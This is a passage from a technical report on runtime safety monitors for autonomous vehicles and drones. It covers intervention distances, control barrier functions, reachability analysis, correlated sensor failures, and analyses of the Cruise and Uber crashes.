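| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, checking the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules, looking several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor detected no mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or fuel. Comparing the two mission monitors is more informative. The one that checked only the current state found many faults but completed no more missions, because it often acted too late. The one that looked ahead did complete more. A smaller test with a learned driving policy had a similar result, with the look-ahead monitor raising the success rate from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

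The look-ahead monitor also rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. Of its 30 failed missions, 24 involved a breach of the driving-safety limits. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, activated in all 30 but did not prevent the failures. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs a stronger fallback that can also replan the route.

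Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the monitor meant to detect them, so the monitor may do less well against faults they did not think of. Entering a restricted region is also much like leaving the drone's permitted airspace, so a design that let the car enter such a region in 15% of runs would be unacceptable for constraint A.

### Hidden dependence

Suppose the drone's planner heads for the boundary on one flight in 1,000, and the enforcement layer fails on one flight in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen, and the drone breaches the boundary, on one flight in 10 million. But if a single fault, such as a bad position reading, causes both to fail on one flight in 100,000, breaches become about 100 times as common, and improving the planner will barely reduce them.

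*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) warns that dividing a system into modules does not make the modules independent. Engineers also have to look for shared causes of failure in the sensors, data processing, hardware and development tools. F3269-21 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so a developer who follows it still has to do much of this work separately.

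**Sensors and data.** In the rover, the network and the monitor both used distances from the same lidar. If the lidar missed a glass door, the network would drive towards it and the monitor would not intervene. Using several sensors does not always solve this. Cofer describes an aircraft that taxied guided by a neural network, while three monitors estimated its distance from the centreline using GPS, a camera and an inertial sensor respectively. But the camera's estimate could reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor took its starting point from whichever of the other two was better. If the camera misread the centreline, the error could therefore spread to all three monitors.

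The software that prepares the data can also be a shared weak point. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that if designers place the monitor and its data processing inside the learned function's boundary, the monitor may have the same level of assurance as the function it guards.

**Processors and timing.** If the planner and monitor share a processor, a busy planner can delay the monitor. The hypervisor in Nesti and colleagues' experiment reduces this risk by reserving processor cores and memory for each, but a fault in the hypervisor or the chip could still stop both. The rover's safe domain ran a cut-down version of Linux, which is still far too large to verify completely, so it fails the reference monitor's third condition.

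Hobbs and colleagues recommend using "heartbeat" signals to detect stopped components and checking that incoming data are physically reasonable. The data checks matter because a fallback that acts on bad data can cause an accident. For example, a faulty navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

**Power.** When the drone's motors accelerate hard, the voltage could drop and restart the planner and the monitor at the same time. Even a perfectly isolated monitor cannot brake the drone if the main battery fails, because braking relies on the motors, which that battery powers.

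For constraint A, the engineers should put the monitor and the braking routine on a small separate processor with its own power regulator and satellite receiver. That processor should brake the drone if the planner's heartbeat stops, and the motor controllers should start a controlled descent if the monitor's heartbeat stops. Two satellite receivers can still make the same error beside a tall building, so the monitor also needs a different kind of check, such as comparing the reported movement with readings from an inertial sensor. The additional parts make the drone heavier, so the engineers will have to measure its braking again.

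## Setting the point of intervention and choosing the fallback

Suppose the engineers measure the heavier drone's braking and still get 5 m/s². They can then work out how far from the boundary the monitor must intervene. If the monitor waited until the drone crossed the boundary, braking could only shorten the breach.

### The distance for constraint A

The drone keeps flying at its speed v during the delay τ between a sensor reading and the start of braking. It then brakes at a rate b. It may also be up to e metres closer to the boundary than the monitor's estimate. The monitor must therefore step in at a distance of

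D = vτ + v²/2b + e

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and the 3-metre margin for position error and the drone's own size, this comes to 4.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 30 metres. Other conditions give other distances:

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 4.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 6 + 40 + 3 = 49 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 15 + 22.5 + 3 = 40.5 m |
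| 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 4.5 + 28.1 + 3 = 35.6 m |
| 12 m/s | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 3.6 + 14.4 + 3 = 21 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so flying a third faster adds 19 metres. The delay is easier to underestimate. It includes the age of the position reading, the monitor's calculation, the switch and the motors' response. The engineers need the longest possible delay, not the average. A satellite receiver that reports once a second could account for a 1-second delay by itself.

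The formula also assumes that the drone doesn't speed up during the delay. The flight controller's speed cap ensures this at 15 m/s, but not at lower speeds. At 10 m/s the formula gives 16 metres. If the planner accelerates at 5 m/s² throughout the delay, the drone reaches 11.5 m/s and needs about 19.5 metres. The engineers should allow for this acceleration, as the RSS rule for following distances does.

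### The safe set and forward invariance

Whether the drone is in the safe set, where the fallback can still prevent a breach, depends on its distance m from the boundary and its speed v towards it. The room the drone has left is

h = m − 3 − v²/2b

and the safe set is every state in which h is at least zero. At 15 m/s it ends 25.5 metres from the boundary. The monitor steps in at 30 metres so that the drone is still inside the safe set when the brakes take hold.

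A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set stays in it while that controller is running. The set of states that satisfy constraint A is not forward invariant, because from some of them the drone can no longer stop in time.

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a smoothly defined set is forward invariant if h is never falling at a point where h = 0, so engineers need to check only the edge of the set. Under full braking, the distance m and the stopping distance v²/2b both shrink by v metres each second, so h stays constant and the drone stays in the safe set. If the real braking is only 4 m/s², the stopping distance shrinks more slowly than m. At full speed, h then falls by 3 metres per second, and the guarantee no longer holds.

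### Control barrier functions

An h that a safety filter can work with is called a control barrier function. The filter's condition, rearranged, limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) require every state considered to have at least one available command that satisfies this inequality. A sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a command then makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it.

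Suppose the drone's engineers choose α(h) = h, with time in seconds. If a is the drone's acceleration towards the boundary, the inequality becomes a ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, leaving the delay aside, the limits are:

| Distance to boundary | Room left (h) | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 20 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 23 m | 10 m | Hold its speed |
| 18 m | 5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
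| 13 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the drone is 18 metres from the boundary, the filter substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s², the closest permitted command. When commands can act in several directions, the filter finds the closest permitted one by optimisation. Ames and colleagues assume a "control-affine" model, in which the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The inequality is then linear in the command, and the optimisation is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

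Finding h is the hard part. For the drone, h comes from the stopping distance, and full braking is just enough to satisfy the inequality at the edge of the safe set. Engineers have no such formula for many nonlinear machines with limited motors or brakes. A poor choice of h can leave the filter with no permitted command when intervention is most necessary.

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. If the drone's next target lies directly behind a restricted zone, the planner may keep steering towards it while the filter cancels the motion, leaving the drone hovering at the zone's edge.

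### Reachability analysis

Engineers who cannot write down h can compute it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which the system might be unable to avoid failure. These states form the backward reachable tube, and the safe set is everything outside it. The calculation treats control as a game in which the controller steers as far as possible from failure while a disturbance, such as wind, pushes towards it as hard as its limits allow. It requires a model of the system's motion and the limits on commands and disturbances, and it returns the safe set and the best evasive command in each state.

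This method evaluates whole future paths, whereas a barrier-function filter uses only how h is changing now. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that this can make the filter short-sighted.

The standard calculation divides the possible states into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot described by two position coordinates and a heading might need 5 million grid points. At 100 points per variable, a drone with three position coordinates and three velocities would need a trillion, and adding its tilt and rotation would bring the total to 10²⁴. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls direct use of the method intractable in most cases. Constraint A avoids this problem because it depends on only two variables.

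Neural networks can replace the grid with an approximation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables. But an approximation can label a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable. *ConDR* (2026) describes a way to train the network to overstate the dangerous region instead. This training does not prove that the network does so everywhere, so engineers would still have to check the result.

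A monitor with an accurate safe set can still intervene too late. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) simulated a robot driving among four obstacles at 0.3 m/s under a controller that did not account for them. A filter took over at the edge of the safe set, but the computer updated its commands only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so the robot could cross the edge between updates. Only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions, although the simulated filter had an exact model and perfect position data.

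Borquez then made the filter act one update earlier, in any state from which the robot could reach the edge before the next update. The drone's 4.5-metre allowance for delay serves the same purpose. In the simulation, between 67 and 86 runs in 100 were now free of collisions. The others failed even though the paper includes a proof that the new filter is safe. The proof assumes that the filter can keep the robot safe once it takes over, but the calculation behind that assumption lets the filter adjust its commands continuously. In the simulation, the filter also had to wait for the next update.

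### Regions of attraction

A region of attraction contains the states from which a particular controller brings the system back to a target and keeps it there. If the system also stays within its limits on the way, engineers can use the region as a safe set for that controller. To find the region for a fallback controller, they need a model of the system running under it. They traditionally look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases under the fallback. This usually produces an ellipse, which is quick to check but may leave out many recoverable states. The ellipse also has to be small enough for the worst conditions the system might meet, even when current conditions are easy.

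Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026) adapt the safe region to the conditions ahead. They worked with a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its planned path. The fallback was a simple path-following program, which could recover from different positions depending on how sharply and in which direction the path curved.

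Before the robot was used, the researchers divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they split the robot's possible positions and headings into small cells and calculated bounds on every path the robot could take from each cell. They accepted a cell if all those paths stayed within the one-metre limit and ended in a small ellipse where the fallback was certain to settle. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

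While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for every curvature range the robot might meet during a recovery. On a straight path, it can therefore ignore the restrictions that a sharp bend would impose. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. The monitor could also choose between a faster fallback and a slower one that could recover from more states.

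In simulations that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one control cycle ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The real robot behaved differently. Adding up the results for all fallbacks and curvatures gives:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Breaches of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
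|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the proof did not cover the physical machine. The longer look-ahead compensated for this, but the researchers chose its length by experiment. By the 3/n rule, 70 interventions without a breach are still compatible with a breach rate of about 4%. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and delay in the safety calculation, which would replace the tuned margin with a calculated one. They have not yet tried the method on systems with many more variables, where the number of cells could become a problem.

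| Method | What engineers must know | Where it stops scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A model of the motion and a suitable h | Finding h for complex machines with limited commands |
| Reachability analysis | A model and the limits on commands and disturbances | Beyond a handful of variables on a grid; learned versions go further but are approximate |
| Region of attraction | A model of the system under a particular fallback | Simple ellipses become too cautious; more accurate regions need many cells |

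### Missed and false interventions

A larger margin reduces the risk of a missed intervention but causes more false ones. Suppose the planner often flies at full speed to within 35 metres of the boundary and then turns back. A monitor that intervenes at 30 metres does not interrupt these flights. If the engineers allow for a 1-second delay and move the threshold to 40.5 metres, the monitor will interrupt them all.

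The right balance between unnecessary and missed interventions depends on how much harm each could do. An unnecessary hover wastes a minute of the drone's battery, while a missed intervention could put it in a helicopter's path, so its engineers should accept quite a few false stops. A car's engineers have less freedom because unnecessary braking can itself increase the risk of a crash. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a recall notice covering 1,194 driverless Cruise vehicles, describes this risk in software that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

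Jäger and colleagues faced the same choice when they estimated the path's curvature. Averaging over many points smoothed out noise but could hide a sharp bend, which might cause a missed intervention. Averaging over a few points followed the bends but let noise trigger false interventions. They used the longer average on the real robot and still got at least one false intervention, when the navigation software redrew the path.

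Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the drone's engineers would have to shorten the delay, improve the position estimate or lower the speed. At 12 m/s, the monitor does not have to intervene until the drone is 21 metres from the boundary.

### Chattering and handing control back

The allowance for delay can cause chattering, the rapid switching between planner and fallback. Suppose the monitor steps in at 30 metres and the brakes take hold after 0.1 seconds rather than the 0.3 seconds the engineers allowed. The drone has 3 metres to spare. By the time it has slowed to 10 m/s, it is 16 metres from the boundary, which is exactly the intervention distance at that speed. A monitor that applies only the distance formula will return control to the planner there. If the planner accelerates, the monitor will step in again on the next cycle. The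 constraint may still hold, but the jerky commands wear out the motors and make the camera images useless.

Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot has entered a small ellipse around its path, well inside the boundary at which the monitor would intervene. Requiring the robot to go further into the ellipse made no consistent difference, apparently because the ellipse already left enough room. To prevent chattering between the two fallbacks, the monitor may switch only to one that recovers faster, so the switching soon stops.

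A similar rule for the drone might return control to the planner 40 metres from the boundary. A drone that has braked to a hover is only a few metres from the boundary, so the fallback would first have to fly it slowly back to that point. The engineers should also limit how many times the planner gets control back, because whatever sent the drone towards the boundary may still be wrong. After a third intervention in five minutes, for example, the enforcement layer could keep control until the remote pilot has looked at the problem.

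### When stopping is not safe

An implicit monitor can't simulate the fallback forever, so a method described by Hobbs and colleagues requires the simulated path to end in a "backup set", where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. The drone can hover at least 3 metres inside the boundary, but only until its battery runs down, and it may be in the path of a helicopter. A parked car can wait much longer, unless it is on a level crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Auto GCAS pulls up instead.

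The choice of fallback contributed to severe injuries in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it hit her and ran over her. It stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis gives this sequence:

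| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts the pull-over manoeuvre, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | The traction control system reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

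After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, which kept the car where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", which moved it out of traffic. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this information detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat the position as unacceptable. Without the wheel-speed mismatch, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

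Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. The pull-over manoeuvre worked as designed, but the car should not have moved. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the speed of the decision. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a short wait for their assessment would have been justified despite public pressure to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic. The industry calls the end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped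 state, whose risk need not be minimal. He advises treating the commissioned reports as the most favourable account of Cruise's conduct. Their finding about the attentive driver is therefore more convincing, because it counts against the company.

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between about 5% and 39%, so another five million miles of road testing would probably not have exposed the flaw.

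A fallback that moves the vehicle needs its own constraints. Cruise's manoeuvre relied on one judgement about the impact, and nothing required the software to locate the pedestrian before the car moved. If the judgement about the impact is uncertain, the safer default after a collision is usually to stay still and call for help, unless staying exposes people to a greater danger, such as a fire.

The drone's engineers also need more than one fallback. When the drone nears the boundary, it should brake to a hover and then fly slowly back inside. If it has lost its position, it should descend, because flying back could take it the wrong way. It should first check that nobody is underneath, which requires another sensor because neither its satellite receiver nor its inertial sensor can detect a person. If it has hit someone and is lying on the ground, it should stop its motors, because trying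 to hover would keep the propellers turning against the person.

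## Guarding a system when the monitor must also perceive

The monitor for constraint A needs the drone's position and speed, which a satellite receiver and an inertial sensor can supply. For constraint B, which keeps the drone 10 metres from people, the monitor usually needs a neural network that recognises people in camera images. The drone's planner relies on a similar network. If a technician in dark clothes stands in shadow, both networks may miss the technician, and the monitor will not stop the drone.

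### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if conventionally verified components can check and enforce its critical properties without using AI for either perception or action. Their example is an unmanned aircraft inside a geofence, where ordinary navigation can detect a violation and ordinary guidance can correct it. A system is "unassuredly guarded" if the guard itself depends on AI, typically to perceive its surroundings. In a driverless car, verified software can check whether a manoeuvre would hit anything in the car's model of the road, but a learned perception system builds that model. If the model omits a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that would hit them can pass the check even though the software works correctly.

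The same machine can fall into both classes. The inspection drone is assuredly guarded for constraint A but unassuredly guarded for constraint B when the monitor contains a neural network.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about 28 metres when braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software could apply.

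| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
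| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

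The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited for one second. If it could no longer prevent the collision after that, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Removing the wait would have achieved little by itself, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds left. Uber later removed the wait, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact.

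Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also replicated the crash on a test track with a dummy. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

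The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

### Braking for anything solid

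Uber's sensors had detected an obstacle in time, but its software could not consistently identify it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that a car only needs to know where obstacles are to avoid a collision. Its monitor uses a conventional program that separates lidar points on the ground from the rest, which it groups into obstacles. If the learned perception system misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the monitor stops the car.

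Because the program is simple geometry, they could derive a rule for what it is guaranteed to detect. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If a were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would detect anything half a metre tall within 40 metres. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that distance from √(2 × 7 × 40), or about 24 m/s, ignoring reaction time. To guarantee stopping for objects 20 centimetres tall, which the program detects only within 10 metres, the car would have to keep below 12 m/s.

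The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe. She began to enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. A monitor that reacted only to objects in the lane might still have saved her, because the car could stop in about 21 metres at the hardest braking the road surface allowed. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 27 metres, which left almost no time to react.

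Bloomfield and Rushby object that such guards are crude. They point out that forward collisions are only one kind of accident, citing a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. Sudden stops also create risks, and a system with more sophisticated perception could often detect trouble earlier and respond more gently. They also give the opposing argument that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because a crash can have many causes but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve.

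The drone's job is to fly close to solid objects, so a guard that kept it 10 metres from every obstacle would prevent it from inspecting a wall. The engineers could give the guard a map of the building and have it treat anything not on the map as a person. This would protect someone walking across the yard, but the guard might classify a worker pressed against the scaffolding as part of the building.

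### Separate sensors, separate networks

A second sensor helps only if it detects what the first one misses and the software combines the two sensibly. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but its software gave priority to some sensors over others and to more recent detections, which contributed to the changing classifications.

Suppose a planner's perception and a monitor's perception each fail in one scene in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of scenes. Now suppose that one scene in 1,000 is hard, with low sun or heavy rain, and that each system fails in a tenth of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each still has an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Even if their failures are independent within the hard scenes, both fail in 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵ of all scenes, which is 1,000 times as often as in the first case.

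Real sensors show this pattern. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. Their results give the following miss rates:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, actual |
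|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

These misses are from a demanding benchmark, which also counts a detection as a miss if it is too far from the object's true position. They are not the failure rates of a car that tracks objects over time. The second sensor is clearly worth having, since it cuts the lidar's misses within 10 metres by two-thirds. But at every distance, the two sensors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent.

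Some faults affect sensor data before the software combines it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites frozen frames and delays as examples, and warns that redundancy alone may not be enough when several sensors degrade together.

Training two networks separately does not make their errors independent either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …*, varied the training data, design and starting weights of networks that classified small images. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.6. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, though not well enough to match independent systems.

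If two networks each fail at rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each network fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both fail together with probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the second network removes only 40% of the failures. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives about 10⁻⁶, 100 times the 10⁻⁸ expected if the failures were independent. The value of 0.6 comes from simple image tasks and may not apply to a driverless car, but developers would need evidence of a correlation near 0.0001 to claim anything close to 10⁻⁸.

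Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to obtain that evidence. Showing that two systems almost never fail together takes about as much testing as showing directly that the combined system almost never fails. They also do not expect developers to run out of hard cases. They doubt that any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

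### Layers of defence

Diverse perception can still be useful if the safety argument does not depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as their model. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope, and a verified shutdown system is the last resort. Emergency shutdowns are expensive, so the limitation system is worthwhile even if nobody can say exactly how reliable it is.

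In a car, the corresponding layers would be the learned driving system, a separate safety system with its own learned perception, and simple emergency braking. Suppose the driving system correctly identifies a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency braking cannot tell what the object is, so it would stop the car sharply. The safety system could change lanes first. If it failed, the emergency braking would still work.

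The layers must not all depend on the same model of the road. Uber's collision check used the positions and predicted paths that its perception system had produced, so it inherited the errors in them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that giving the planner and monitor separate models is not much better unless something compares the two models, because the monitor's may be the wrong one. They prefer to combine diverse perception into a single model and back it with a conventional guard that does not use that model.

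In Tempe, the extra layers existed but were inactive or inattentive. Each layer therefore needs its own entry in the constraint's record, so that when someone asks to switch one off, a reviewer can see which layers would remain.

### Easier conditions and easier tasks

Another approach is to make perception easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with a guard suited to it. In slow traffic, this might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. Each guard would have less to do and should make fewer false interventions. However, the mechanism that selects the right guard needs the same level of assurance as the guards.

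Developers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the task. A driverless shuttle on a shared street must recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, but one on a dedicated track needs less sophisticated perception. Likewise, the drone's operator could fence off the inspection site and keep everyone out during flights. Constraint B would then follow from constraint A, provided the permitted airspace ended at least 10 metres inside the fence. Someone could still enter through an open gate or already be on the site, but a guard at the entrance and a search before take-off could reduce these risks.

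### Synergistic Simplex

Many systems must share space with people, so their guards have to be less disruptive. Perception Simplex may stop for a parked car in the next lane because its monitor has no information about where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends the design so that the learned system and the verified monitor exchange information.

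When the monitor rejects a planned action, it first sends the planner the constraint that the action would break, such as the position of an obstacle. The planner then proposes another action, and if that also fails the check, the monitor brakes. Letting the planner try again does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the monitor's check is correct and a safe action is still available.

The monitor also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate preserves the original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. They rule out letting the monitor use anything that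 feeds into the learned system's obstacle detection, such as sensor preprocessing, because one fault could then defeat both the learned detector and the monitor.

The guarantee covers cases in which obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. If lane detection also fails, the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both functions fail, the chance of an unsafe action is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the chances are 20% and 56%, compared with 92% for a car with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk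 as marginal, but their proof sets no limit on f₃, and if every lane fault misled the monitor, the car would be no safer in such cases than one without it.

Their independence condition also allows two outputs to fail from a common cause. In their car, one neural network detects both lane boundaries and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, but low sun could make both wrong.

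They tested the borrowed lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with one in a neighbouring lane:

| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
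|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance. The collision results are weaker evidence, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the proof.

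The network in CARLA could not accept constraints from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator, nuPlan. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the monitor brakes. Nobody has yet tested the two exchanges together in one car.

The paper lists ten assumptions, including that the sensors do not fail, that lane detection is correct in the scenarios tested, and that obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, which makes it useful on motorways with separated carriageways. Handling people who step into the road remains an open problem.

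### Constraint B on the drone

People near the drone move, so its monitor must detect them early enough to allow for their movement as well as the drone's. If someone walks towards the drone at 1.5 m/s, and the 0.3-second delay and 5 m/s² braking from constraint A still apply, a drone flying at 15 m/s must detect them at 10 + 4.5 + 22.5 + 5 = 42 metres, where the last term is how far they walk before the drone stops. At 5 m/s, the distance falls to 10 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 2 = 16 metres. Flying slowly near people therefore shortens the braking distance and also lets the monitor work at a range where, in Cao and colleagues' street scenes, both sensors missed far fewer objects.

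The drone's fallback has to be backing away or climbing, since hovering is not enough if the person keeps walking. Backing away requires clear space behind the drone, and climbing requires clear space above it.

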